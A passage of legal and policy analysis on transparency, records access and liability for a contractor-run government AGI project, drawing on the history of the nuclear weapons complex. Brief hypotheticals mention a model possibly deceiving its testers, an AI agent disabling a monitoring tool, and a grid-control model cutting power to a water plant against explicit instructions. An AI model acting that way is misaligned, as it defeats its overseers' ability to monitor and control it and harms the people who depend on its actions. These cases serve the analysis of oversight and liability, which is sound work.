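Government-owned records can also stay closed. If a contractor certifies that releasing technical data would harm the data's commercial value, or claims a legal privilege, the regulation makes the records available only when the government has a copy. A frontier lab would probably certify nearly all its training logs, since rivals could learn from them which methods work. The regulation requires officials to apply the policy in a way that maximizes disclosure about public health and safety, the environment and employee grievances. But the contract clause makes files on employee concerns the contractor's property, so the department may have no right to release some of these records.

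Even if a document qualifies as an agency record, the agency can withhold it under one of the act's nine exemptions. The Congressional Research Service (2020) explains that the drafters wanted to protect certain private and governmental interests as well as inform the public. One exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. It generally only has to show that it keeps the information private and, perhaps, that the government promised to do the same.

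Another exemption covers properly classified information. Officials can classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or if someone else produced it for the government. Nearly everything in a government-owned AGI project would meet that condition, while much of a private lab's own research does not. Government ownership would therefore bring more records under FOIA but also make them easier to classify.

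Some of this secrecy is justified. Anyone can file a request, including a rival company or a foreign citizen, and a detailed account of a training run could help either one build a similar model. Agencies must still release the parts of a document that no exemption covers, and a judge can read the rest in private to check whether it is exempt.

### The lawsuits over contractors' grades

NNSA writes the yearly evaluations that determine contractors' fees and does not classify them. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a disarmament group in Santa Fe, still had to sue twice to see them.

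From 2009 NNSA withheld the evaluations, arguing that they contained sensitive contracting information and should stay private for three years, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Watchdog Group to Sue Over Release of Contractor Performance Reviews*. The concern had some basis, since a rival bidder could exploit a bad report. But after the watchdog group sued in March 2012, NNSA began releasing the full evaluations within three working days, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2022).

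In December 2019 NNSA went back to publishing only three- or four-page summaries. The group requested the full versions the next month and received an electronic acknowledgment without a tracking number. Three other organizations asked for the same documents. In September 2022 the group sued again, with a broader demand. Agencies must post records online once people have requested them three or more times, so the group asked the court to make NNSA post every future evaluation without waiting for a request.

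NNSA posted the full evaluations for fiscal 2022 on March 9, 2023, more than three years after Nuclear Watch New Mexico's request. The group's *In Response to Lawsuit, NNSA Releases FY 2022 Performance Evaluation Reports* (2023) quotes passages that a short summary would probably omit. NNSA rated Triad Very Good overall at Los Alamos but wrote that the company had "not instilled a culture of consistent production." Several projects to install plutonium equipment were behind schedule. In two places, NNSA blacked out the three sentences that followed a criticism.

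The group called the outcome a good legal precedent, although an agency's decision to post documents does not bind other agencies as a court ruling might. The decision has held so far. When the Department of Energy updated its page of frequently requested NNSA documents in August 2026, the page listed evaluations for every year from 2019 to 2025. NNSA completed the latest Los Alamos evaluation on December 12, 2025, and had posted it by early March 2026.

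Other assessments remain closed. The deputy energy secretary ordered a special study of the troubled program to make plutonium cores, or pits, and the Energy Department finished it in December 2025. Nuclear Watch New Mexico complained in *Feds Give Los Alamos Lab “Very Good” in Accelerating Nuclear Arms Race* (2026) that the public still could not read the study, although hearings on the program's environmental effects were due within months. The group sued for the study in August (Horwath, *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study*, 2026).

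### Data made jointly with companies

When a government laboratory does research with a company under a cooperative research and development agreement, federal law lets the laboratory withhold some of the results for up to five years. The rule covers results that would have counted as trade secrets or confidential commercial information if they had come from the company alone. Without it, competitors might be able to request the results of an experiment that the company helped pay for.

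The Energy Department now applies the rule to AI. Fermilab's *Clause H.46* (2026), added to the laboratory's operating contract in July, covers work under one funding call for the Genesis Mission. Subcontracts for this work must use one of two sets of terms. Under the open terms, the government receives unlimited rights in all delivered data, and the clause encourages publication. Under the proprietary terms, a company can mark "Curated Data and Model Data" as protected, normally for up to five years after they are first produced.

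The clause defines Curated Data as any data generated in the project's second milestone and Model Data as any data generated in the third, "Creation of an AI Model." The definition of data covers recorded information in any form but excludes financial and administrative records. Model Data therefore seems to include the weights, the training logs and the results of tests run while the model was being built.

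Suppose a company and Fermilab train a model in August 2026, and a test during training shows that it gives users dangerous laboratory instructions. The result is Model Data, so the company could keep it from the public until August 2031. The department could show it to other contractors and evaluators in confidence, but the notice has no exception for warning the public. The clause must be consistent with the federal statute, so a requester could argue that a safety failure isn't a trade secret. The company would answer that the result reveals how its product performs.

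Five years is a long time in this field, given that ChatGPT was less than four years old when the department wrote the clause. The government can remove the protection early if the company shares the data without confidentiality terms or breaks the clause's limits on foreign access. After the protection ends, the government gets unlimited rights, but only in data that the company has delivered. It can then publish that data but doesn't have to. Still, the public is better off under this clause than with a purely private project, whose owner could keep the same results secret forever.

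The clause separately defines an "AI Artifact," which includes weights, prompts, outputs and test suites, but leaves rights in artifacts to a further agreement between the partners. The public contract therefore doesn't show who owns the finished model.

### Sorting the records of an AGI project

No court or agency has classified most of the records below, so the table is analysis rather than settled law. It shows each record's likely status before any exemptions apply. The last column assumes a partnership on terms like Fermilab's proprietary clause.

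| Record | Energy Department M&O contract | Ordinary service contract | Joint project with a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Government-owned, but the contractor could restrict access by certifying their commercial value | The company's, unless the contract requires delivery | Protected for up to five years |
| Evaluation results | Government-owned; the same commercial limit may apply | Open to requests once the agency has them; raw results probably stay private | Protected if produced while building the model |
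| Incident reports | Government-owned, with the best case for release; related legal and personnel files belong to the contractor | Open to requests once the company reports to the agency | Unclear; administrative reports fall outside the protected data |
| Model instructions | Government-owned if written for the project | The company's, unless officials receive or approve them | Depends on the partners' agreement |
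| Internal messages | Government-owned if about the work; the contractor's if sent to headquarters or covered by legal privilege | The company's | The company's, unless they record protected data |
| AI agents' activity logs | Government-owned if the agents do contract work | The company's or its cloud provider's | Protected if produced while building the model; otherwise depends on the agreement |

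The exception for messages to corporate headquarters would matter far more in an AGI project than at a nuclear laboratory. Suppose the project's safety lead writes a warning that a model may be deceiving its testers. The warning belongs to the government if she sends it to a colleague at the site, but to the company if she sends it to the chief executive in San Francisco. A university that runs a physics laboratory has few reasons to discuss technical results with its head office, while a frontier lab would do so constantly, particularly if a problem also affected its commercial models. An agency could fix this by limiting the exception to messages about the company's other business.

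Thousands of AI agents could write more logs in a day than a FOIA office could review in a year. A requester also has to describe the records well enough for officials to find them, and someone who doesn't know that an agent disabled a monitoring tool on a certain night can't easily ask for the log. The Energy Department's clause at least requires contractors to keep records under federal retention schedules, whoever owns them, whereas a lab that sold ordinary access to its models might delete the logs after 30 days.

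An agency could get better terms under an ordinary contract too. A federal records regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, directs agencies to specify in their contracts that the government owns and will receive the records needed to document contractor-run programs. If the government controlled a lab only through informal pressure, it would have no contract in which to include those terms.

### What Congress and inspectors can see

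Officials can read much more than the public can. The Energy Department may inspect, copy and audit all the records its M&O contractors hold under the contract, including the five contractor-owned categories, and contracting officers cannot negotiate away this right. The department's inspector general can subpoena documents. FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress, and a committee can subpoena a contractor directly. Fermilab's notice on protected data restricts disclosure only outside the federal government and its contractors, so the department could probably give a committee the dangerous test result in confidence.

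GAO used these access rights to find weaknesses in cleanup contractors' assurance systems and published its findings. A secret AGI project might reasonably rely on bodies like GAO for most of its oversight, since they can protect sensitive details while telling the public about a failure.

Auditors' access rights are weaker under other contracts. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that GAO could examine a drug company's direct costs under fixed-price contracts but not its general spending on research and marketing. If an agency bought AI services at a fixed price, the lab could use that ruling to keep auditors from examining much of its research. A memorandum of understanding might give auditors no right to see the lab's files.

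Officials also have to use their access to contractor records. Energy Department headquarters was entitled to know about the radiation events in Idaho, but its officials learned of them when GAO asked. A smaller staff can read fewer records, and in October 2026 GAO examined cuts to NNSA's federal workforce at a time when the agency had its largest workload since the Cold War.

A member of Congress without a committee's backing usually has little more right to documents than any other requester, and the majority party controls most subpoenas. Members who read classified findings can't freely describe them to voters. Officials can already read the pit study, for example, but people who want to comment on the program's plans cannot. An AGI agency could reduce this problem by requiring the contractor to send every serious incident report to federal storage within a day, and by publishing an unclassified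 version on a fixed schedule.

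## Who pays when something goes wrong

Two kinds of legal protection affect who pays after an accident at a contractor-run site. An indemnity is a government promise to pay damages that the contractor would otherwise owe, so the victim still receives the money. A defense blocks the claim, so the victim gets nothing from the contractor. Nuclear sites rely mainly on an indemnity, but that indemnity would not cover most harms from AI.

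### The nuclear indemnity

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides the broadest protection. Under the act, owners of commercial reactors have to buy insurance and pool their money, but Energy Department contractors pay nothing, and the department promises to cover their legal liability for a nuclear incident. The department's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains that Congress made this promise mandatory in 1988 for all contract work with a nuclear risk, and that it applies even if the contract omits the standard clause.

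The indemnity protects anyone who might be liable, including people with no connection to the contract. A 1957 Senate report gives the example of an airline whose poorly maintained plane crashes into a reactor. The indemnity also covers a contractor that causes an accident through gross negligence or willful misconduct. Testimony to the U.S. Senate in 2002 contrasted this with the indemnity for defense contractors, which has limits in cases of willful misconduct.

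A 2018 inflation adjustment set the limit at about $13.7 billion per incident in the United States. The next adjustment was due in 2023, when consumer prices were about a fifth higher, which implies a limit of roughly $16.5 billion. If damages exceed the limit, the president must send Congress a plan for full compensation. Congress promised in the act to do whatever is necessary, but a court probably couldn't force it to pay. The indemnity covers sabotage and terrorism but excludes workers' compensation claims, acts of war, and damage to property used in the activity that caused the accident.

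After a major release of radiation, victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. One federal court hears all the cases, and the department can make emergency payments before any judgment. In March 2024, Congress extended the act to the end of 2065 and quadrupled the coverage for incidents abroad to $2 billion, Exchange Monitor reported.

The Price-Anderson Act covers only harm from the hazardous properties of nuclear material. If an AI model working for an Energy Department contractor caused a plutonium release, the lab that built the model would probably have full protection. The act would not apply if the same model caused a blackout.

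### Indemnity for other hazards

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets some agencies indemnify contractors for "unusually hazardous" risks in work that helps national defense. This protection is optional, and it requires a senior official's approval and a contract that defines the risk. The law sets no fixed ceiling, so the government could promise more than it does under Price-Anderson.

The Department of Energy's report describes this indemnity as excluding gross negligence and willful misconduct, but the standard clause it quotes has a narrower exclusion, which applies only to willful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's principal officials. Even then, the contractor loses protection only for the government's claims and for damage to the contractor's own property. The government would still pay injured third parties. An agency could use this law to cover the theft of model weights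 or the loss of control over a model, as long as the project served national defense.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits claims against companies that sell security products. After the September 11 attacks, these companies feared lawsuits if their products failed to stop an attack. The Department of Homeland Security can approve a product and set the amount of insurance its seller must carry. If the Secretary of Homeland Security later declares an attack an act of terrorism, victims can sue only the seller and can recover no more than the required insurance, and the government doesn't pay the rest. With a higher level of approval, the seller is presumed to have a complete defense unless victims prove fraud or willful misconduct in the application.

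### Defenses for following government instructions

The government contractor defense comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward against the water. The Court held that state law cannot make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

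- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to those specifications.
- The supplier warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Without the third condition, a supplier could gain by hiding a danger. But the condition doesn't require a supplier to look for dangers it doesn't know about.

An older defense covers work as well as products. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Company* (1940), a contractor building dikes in the Missouri River washed away part of a family's land. The Court ruled the contractor not liable because Congress had authorized the project and the contractor had done what the government directed. Lawyers often call this protection derivative immunity.

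In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that a contractor cannot immediately appeal when a judge rejects its *Yearsley* defense. Immigration detainees had sued GEO Group, a private prison company, over forced work and pay of $1 a day. The trial judge rejected GEO's defense because the government had neither directed nor required these practices, according to the Federalist Society. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) explains that GEO must wait for a final judgment to appeal, because *Yearsley* protects it from liability but not from being sued. An AGI contractor could therefore have to hand over documents and go through a trial before an appeals court considered its defense.

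A second, more important ruling came in April. In 2016, a suicide bomber wounded Winston Hencely, a soldier, at an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for Fluor, a military contractor, and Hencely sued the company for supervising the bomber poorly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), the Court voted 6 to 3 to let the case continue. Fluor had allegedly violated the military's instructions, so it couldn't claim the protection that *Boyle* gives to contractors who follow them.

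The dissenting justices in *Hencely* worried that such trials would expose sensitive documents and require judges to examine military decisions. For example, Fluor will probably argue that the military was responsible for the attack, so the court may have to assess how officials weighed the risks of employing the bomber. An AGI case could raise the same problem. The ruling also gives contractors a reason to ask for detailed written instructions, which could improve supervision but would shift more of the blame to officials.

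### Suing the government

Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. ROA (2026), a military association, explains that before the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, the parents of a child injured by a careless postal driver had to persuade a member of Congress to introduce a bill for their benefit. The act allows claims for negligence by federal employees, with several large exceptions.

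The discretionary function exception protects decisions that involve policy judgment, even bad ones. The government also isn't liable for a contractor's negligence, because the act doesn't count contractors as part of a federal agency. Other exceptions cover wartime combat and injuries abroad. Victims cannot win punitive damages or hold the government liable without proving fault. A separate court doctrine bars claims by service members for injuries connected to their service, as Law & Crime notes in its account of *Hencely*.

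Together, these rules can leave a victim with nobody to sue. If an official knowingly accepts a dangerous design to save money, the discretionary function exception may protect the government while *Boyle* protects the contractor.

People exposed to fallout from nuclear tests faced a similar problem. In 1984 Congress converted their lawsuits against test contractors into claims against the government, and the courts then dismissed the claims under the discretionary function exception. Congress created a separate compensation program in 1990. The Congressional Research Service cites the 1984 law as an example of how Congress could protect military contractors after *Hencely*.

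| Protection | When it applies | Who benefits | Ceiling | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson indemnity | A nuclear incident arises from Energy Department contract work | Anyone who is liable | $13.7 billion in 2018, adjusted for inflation | Non-nuclear harm, war, workers' compensation, some property at the site |
| Public Law 85-804 | An official has approved it and the contract defines the risk | The contractor, and subcontractors if approved | None fixed by law | Some losses caused by senior managers' willful misconduct |
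| SAFETY Act | Homeland Security has approved the product and declares an act of terrorism | The seller, its suppliers and its customers | The seller's required insurance | Harm without a terrorism declaration |
| *Boyle* defense | The product meets precise, approved specifications | The contractor | Blocks the claim | Departures from the design, known dangers the contractor hid |
| *Yearsley* defense | The government lawfully authorized and directed the act | The contractor | Blocks the claim | Acts outside or against instructions |
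| Exceptions to the Tort Claims Act | The claim concerns a policy judgment, a contractor's negligence or combat | The government | Blocks the claim | Federal employees' carelessness in routine work |

### Who paid for Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium cores for nuclear warheads. Dow Chemical ran it from the 1950s until 1975, followed by Rockwell International until 1989. On June 6, 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten such crimes in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million. Prosecutors did not charge any individuals.

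Neighbors sued both companies in 1990, arguing that plutonium from the plant had contaminated their land and reduced its value. In February 2006 a jury awarded them $554 million, according to *Cook v. Rockwell International Corporation*, an account by their law firm, Berger Montague. Two years later, the judge entered a judgment of $925 million. Claims Journal's *Former Rocky Flats Contractors Ordered to Pay $925 Million* (2008) breaks this down into $725 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The Price-Anderson Act now restricts punitive damages.

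An appeals court threw out the judgment in 2010 because the jury instructions had misstated what counts as a nuclear incident. In 2015 the same court let the neighbors rely on Colorado's nuisance law instead. The companies settled for $375 million in May 2016. Rockwell's share was $244 million and Dow's was $131 million, the Associated Press (2016) reported.

Both companies expected the Energy Department to repay them in full. A Dow spokeswoman had already said that any costs or judgments would have "no financial impact on Dow," according to RT Specialty's *Appeals Court Backs Claim under State Law in Colorado’s Rocky Flats Case*. In 2016 the department accepted liability for only some claims. Its 2023 report lists the case among claims under the indemnity and puts federal payments on such claims at up to "several hundreds of millions of dollars." Rocky Flats is the only case in the report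 that seems large enough for the top figure, so taxpayers probably paid most or all of the settlement.

About 15,000 people were involved in the Rocky Flats lawsuit, and many died before it ended, according to CBS News' *Rocky Flats Reaches $375 Million Settlement*. The $375 million came to about $25,000 each before legal fees. The cleanup cost $7 billion, according to Courthouse News. Rockwell's fine was about a quarter of 1 percent of the cleanup cost.

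### Whether indemnity makes contractors careless

Critics argue that a company will spend less on preventing accidents if the government pays for the damage. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) finds this flaw in the fees that commercial reactor operators once paid for federal indemnity. The government based each fee on the plant's maximum power output, so operating a plant more safely did not reduce its fee. Energy Department contractors pay no fee for their indemnity.

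Contractors reply that no competent company would accept the work without the indemnity. Brown (2021), writing for a group of them, argues that a large accident could bankrupt a private company and leave victims without compensation. Most of the contractors that commented to the Energy Department said they might stop working for it without the indemnity. Private insurance isn't a realistic substitute, because the main American nuclear insurer routinely refuses to cover the department's contractors. In 1998 the insurer estimated that it could offer at most $200 million of coverage, about 2 percent of the indemnity at the time.

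The department also considers the indemnity cheaper than insurance. It estimated in 1998 that premiums for 60 contractors would cost $30 million to $120 million a year, or at least $720 million over 24 years. The Rocky Flats settlement and a 2019 radiation leak in Seattle together cost about $525 million, not counting other claims. The Seattle leak was a small accident, in which a Los Alamos subcontractor broke open a sealed radioactive source at the University of Washington, but the cleanup and other costs came to about $150 million.

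The contractors' warnings are self-interested, and they remain untested because Congress has never let the indemnity lapse permanently. But they are plausible for a company that earns $25 million a year and could face billions of dollars in claims. Raising such a company's liability from $1 billion to $10 billion would probably not make it more careful, since either amount would bankrupt it.

This argument doesn't justify protecting the contractor from all losses. The government could pay victims in full and then recover, say, up to three years' fees from a contractor whose managers had been grossly negligent. A contractor could survive a loss of that size, and its managers would have a reason to avoid it.

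The department relies on other penalties to keep contractors careful, including the fines that Congress introduced when it made the indemnity mandatory. The main weakness of these penalties is that fee cuts and dismissal can't punish a company for damage discovered after it leaves. At Rocky Flats, Rockwell paid a fine and lost the contract, but Dow had left 14 years before the raid and faced no comparable penalty.

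### A cyberattack using stolen weights

Suppose a criminal group copies a model's weights from a government-owned data center through a connection that should have been closed. The group uses the model to shut down hospital computers across several states, and patients die. Their families sue the company that runs the data center.

The families first have to show that the company is responsible for what the thieves did, which is difficult because courts often treat a later crime as the real cause of an injury. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that nuclear law is a precedent for holding operators liable when they fail to maintain adequate security. A state court wouldn't have to follow it, though a judge might agree that theft was the danger the company was supposed to guard against.

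The company's defense would then depend largely on its security plan. If the plan required the company to close the connection and it didn't, *Hencely* suggests the lawsuit could continue. If officials had ordered the company to keep the connection open, the company could argue that it was following instructions, and the government could argue that its officials had made a policy judgment about cost and security. The families might then get nothing from either the company or the government.

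Price-Anderson wouldn't apply. Public Law 85-804 would help the contractor only if its contract listed the theft of model weights as a covered risk. Contracts that repay costs often cover other damages the contractor owes to outsiders, but usually only up to the amount Congress has appropriated. The SAFETY Act could limit claims over an approved security product if the Secretary of Homeland Security declared the attack an act of terrorism. The Act probably wouldn't limit claims over the AI model itself unless the department had approved the model as an anti-terrorism product.

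Even if the families won, the company might be unable to pay. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) says OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in insurance coverage, which would be 0.6 percent of a $50 billion loss. A large lab could pay more from its own assets, but a subsidiary created for the project probably couldn't. The parent company's guarantee would therefore have to cover claims by outsiders as well as performance of the contract.

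### A model that acts against instructions

In another case, an agency uses a contractor's model to manage a regional power grid during emergencies. The agency has told the model never to cut power to water treatment plants, and the model has passed every test. During a storm, it cuts power to a plant anyway to protect the rest of the grid, and people who drink the water become ill.

The *Boyle* defense would depend on how the agency wrote its specification. The contractor could say the model conformed to a specification that required it to pass certain tests, but not to one that required it never to disconnect a water plant. An agency that wanted victims to have a claim should specify the behavior. A lab would prefer to promise test results, because nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave in every situation.

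It is also unclear whether the contractor violated its instructions. Fluor allegedly broke the military's rules by supervising poorly, but this company did everything the agency asked, and only its model acted against instructions. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) cites a proposal to treat an autonomous model like an employee, whose employer is responsible for its actions even if the employer was careful. Under that rule, the victims would have a strong argument that the company is liable for what the model did.

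Warnings could matter even more. If the company knew the model sometimes ignored its rules in emergencies and hid this from the agency, the company would lose the *Boyle* defense. If it told officials and they used the model anyway, the company would have a better defense, and the government could argue that its officials had made a policy judgment. Victims could be worse off because the company had been honest. This is a good reason for a compensation fund that doesn't require proof of fault.

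The victims could still sue the government if they found ordinary carelessness by a federal employee, such as a federal operator sleeping through an alarm. A mistake by the model wouldn't be enough, because the Tort Claims Act covers wrongful acts by government employees.

### Protections that need a new law

An agency could give an AGI contractor much of the financial protection that nuclear contractors have. Under Public Law 85-804, it could promise to pay damages from defined AI risks, with no fixed limit. But the promise would be optional, and officials would have to settle its terms before anything went wrong.

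A contract can't reproduce the act's protections for the public. Congress would have to pass a law to send every claim to one federal court, for example, or to remove the need to prove fault. It would also have to decide whether the *Boyle* and *Yearsley* defenses still applied, because an indemnity pays nothing if the contractor isn't liable. The restriction on punitive damages, which protects the contractor, would need legislation too.

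### Adapting nuclear insurance to AI

Most proposals for AI borrow from the commercial side of the Price-Anderson Act, where reactor owners help pay for accidents. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout proposes making the developers of frontier models liable for "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims wouldn't have to prove fault, and only the developer would be liable. The law would cap developers' liability and require them to buy insurance.

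Trout argues that a liability cap needn't make developers careless, because bankruptcy already limits what they can pay. If the cap is well above a company's assets and the company must insure up to it, more money is at stake than the company could pay on its own. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect the company and press for safer methods. Nuclear insurers already do this. The nuclear industry's own safety body also once helped get a utility's senior executives fired after they ignored its warnings.

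For disasters too large for any insurer, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a mandatory federal indemnity, with a fee for each large training run based on its estimated risk. To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts about the chance of various disasters and reward answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy as long as most other respondents are honest. A developer's own estimate could be excluded when its fee is calculated, which would remove the temptation to understate the danger.

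*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests three layers of coverage, like those for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, and the reactor industry collectively covers about $13 billion more. The government is responsible for the rest, although the act leaves the details to Congress. AI labs could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which would give each lab a financial reason to watch the others. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance.

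Trout and colleagues note that the legal scholar Gabriel Weil would expand punitive damages rather than limit liability, so that a company responsible for a near miss paid for the catastrophe it had risked. Weil's approach would need no federal fund, but Trout doubts that courts could estimate those risks consistently. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that lawmakers and insurers may disagree about what counts as an AI incident, which would be a problem for the insurance plans. Radiation is relatively easy to measure, but it may be hard to show that a model contributed to a cyberattack.

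CSIS, a think tank, recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop in stages, starting with a database of AI incidents that insurers can use to estimate losses. Private coverage is already shrinking. State regulators have reportedly approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages from corporate policies. Trout warns on his research page that a badly designed backstop would "simply be a subsidy for AI companies."

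These plans don't address a problem that a contractor-run project would create. If the government reimbursed the contractor's insurance premiums and risk fees as ordinary costs, the contractor would lose nothing when a dangerous training run raised its fee. The contract would have to make the contractor pay at least part of the fee out of its profit. However, the objection that taxpayers would be covering private losses is weaker here, because the government would have ordered the work and might own the model.

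Two Senate bills from 2025 would change AI liability without creating a compensation fund. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers under federal law for defective AI products. Because the *Boyle* defense displaces state law, it could be harder to use against these federal claims. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, if the developers publish certain information about how the models work. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

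## Reforms of the nuclear weapons complex and their results

After many of the failures at nuclear sites, Congress or the Energy Department asked a panel of experts how to run the sites better. By 2015, the national laboratories had been the subject of more than 50 studies in four decades. Jared Cohon, who led one of them, told a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing in 2016 that each group made basically the same recommendations because nobody had carried out the earlier ones (*DOE for the 21st Century*, 2017). The panels still disagreed about some remedies, including how independent the weapons program should be and whether the country needed two laboratories to design warheads. Several complained of too many rules or overseers, even after failures that involved lax supervision.

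### The Galvin report

In February 1995, a task force led by Robert Galvin of the electronics company Motorola finished a ten-month study of ten laboratories. Its report, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), concluded that contractor-operated laboratories had in practice become government-operated. Officials added rules because they wanted to add value, and the rules created work for more officials. Congress's demands for accountability also made officials afraid to leave anything out.

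Some large laboratories had to meet about 30,000 requirements, and many sent their budget documents to more than 100 offices. After an employee of one contractor had a car accident, everyone who drove on laboratory business had to take defensive driving lessons. Senior auditors told the task force that they checked procedures because they had few finished results to judge.

Galvin's group wanted one or more nonprofit corporations to run the laboratories, under trustees appointed by the president. The department would pay for research as a customer, without saying how to do it, and its field offices might have nothing left to do. Members disagreed about whether to include the weapons laboratories.

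The examples of excess are persuasive, but the estimate of savings is weak. It came from people at the laboratories, who guessed anywhere from 10 to 50 percent and would have had more freedom under the change. The task force also claimed that customers don't audit the best companies, but aircraft manufacturers, for example, routinely audit their suppliers.

The department agreed that the system was broken but rejected the proposed corporations as impractical, according to the American Institute of Physics's *DOE Responds to Galvin Report Recommendations* (1995). The department set up a Laboratory Operating Board of officials and private advisers, and promised simpler orders and fewer audits. It also planned to let outside agencies regulate the laboratories, but dropped the idea after trials at a few sites. It therefore continued to own the laboratories, pay for their work and regulate most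 of their nuclear safety.

### The creation of NNSA

Four years later, after the Wen Ho Lee case, Warren Rudman's panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the department had neglected security for decades. The panel called the department "incapable of reforming itself" in a lasting way, even under an energetic Secretary. Like Galvin, it also thought there were too many supervisors, though readers often treat the two findings as opposites.

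*Reorganization*, a chapter by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, described the layers of federal offices above Sandia. The laboratory dealt with several program offices at headquarters and with a local office of about 55 federal employees, which reported to an Albuquerque office of about 1,300. By comparison, the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys spy satellites, used about 250 contracting officers to manage more than 1,000 contracts. It usually kept only one or two people at its largest contractors.

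The comparison is a little unfair, because Albuquerque's total included many people who weren't contracting officers, and they oversaw hazardous nuclear sites. But laboratory staff and officials repeatedly told the panel that the layers produced contradictory orders. At the satellite agency, security officials had a vote in program decisions, and program managers were accountable for any breach.

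Rudman's panel proposed a separate nuclear weapons agency, either fully independent or inside the Energy Department with a director who reported only to the Secretary. It warned that reorganization would almost certainly not be enough without a change in attitudes. According to the Arms Control Association, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson objected that a self-governing agency would undermine the security and oversight offices he had just created.

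Congress chose to create a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). President Clinton signed the law in October 1999, and the agency opened the following March. Its staff took orders from the Secretary of Energy through their own Administrator, and other department officials could not direct them.

At first, Richardson had some department officials do NNSA jobs as well as their own. By April 2000, a House Armed Services panel considered the agency too weak and too dependent on the department to guard nuclear secrets, according to Route Fifty's *Hill blasts DOE security'again* (2000). Los Alamos lost track of the two hard drives a few weeks later. That loss is weak evidence against NNSA, which had inherited the laboratory's habits, but the failures of 2004, 2006 and 2012 are harder to excuse. The department also kept its own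 headquarters staff for subjects such as safety and security while NNSA built up a separate one, so a site could have to satisfy two sets of officials.

### Less inspection, then Y-12

In the mid-2000s, NNSA began to rely more on contractors' own checks. In 2006 it let the Kansas City plant, which makes non-nuclear weapon parts, replace many department orders with commercial standards. Federal staff there also did fewer routine inspections. NNSA reported savings and extended parts of the approach to other sites.

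Kansas City was a relatively safe place to try this approach because inspectors can test parts and reject bad ones before they go into a warhead. Y-12 stored uranium, and by 2012 its federal staff believed they could no longer make the contractor repair a known fault. NNSA became more cautious about the approach after the break-in at Y-12.

In the same years, scientists at the weapons laboratories complained of increasing control. The National Research Council found that scientists needed approval even to bring in visitors without security clearances, and saw a growing aversion to risk in their research. NNSA therefore paid too little attention to the guards' broken cameras while involving itself too much in the scientists' paperwork.

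### The Augustine-Mies panel

The Y-12 break-in led Congress to create another panel, under Norman Augustine, a retired head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. The failure had involved lax supervision, yet the panel's 12 members unanimously recommended fewer audits and inspections, which they considered wasteful and ineffective. Augustine told Congress that the "NNSA experiment" had failed (Nextgov, *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says*, 2014).

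The panel's main finding was that nobody was clearly in charge of the nuclear mission. Mies (2016), in *Prepared Statement by Co-Chairman, Admiral Richard Mies*, argued that no Secretary would give up control of more than 40 percent of the department's budget, especially one who had to certify the weapons to the president every year. He had commanded a submarine and doubted he could have run it if one of its three main departments had been semi-autonomous.

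The panel wanted to replace NNSA with an Office of Nuclear Security inside the department. The Secretary would set policy, and a director serving at least six years would have full authority to carry it out. The panel rejected a fully independent agency because a small agency would have no seat in the cabinet.

The panel also advised replacing award fees with fixed fees and using contract extensions as the main reward for good work. It believed award fees had diverted "substantial energy and resources" from the work. Officials could still have penalized contractors for serious safety and security failures, because the clause covering those failures lets them cut fixed fees too. Augustine, a former Lockheed Martin chief executive, was not a fully neutral judge of contractors' pay, since the company ran Sandia at the time, but NNSA's own staff later gave similar advice.

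Augustine had also investigated the Y-12 break-in for the Energy Secretary. He told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the company in charge and its senior managers lost their jobs, but that he had never been able to find out what happened to the responsible federal officials. "They sort of just moved from one job to another," he said, and he partly blamed civil service rules. A fixed fee or a new office would not have changed how those officials were treated.

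Congress left NNSA in place, and the agency continued to use award fees. But it created an office in January 2015 to check cost estimates independently, and in 2016 it issued new rules on who was responsible for what at each site.

### The 2015 laboratory commission

Cohon and TJ Glauthier, a former deputy energy secretary, led the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories. Its nine members visited all 17 laboratories, heard 85 witnesses and made 36 recommendations. They found that trust between the department and its laboratories had broken down, and they blamed both sides.

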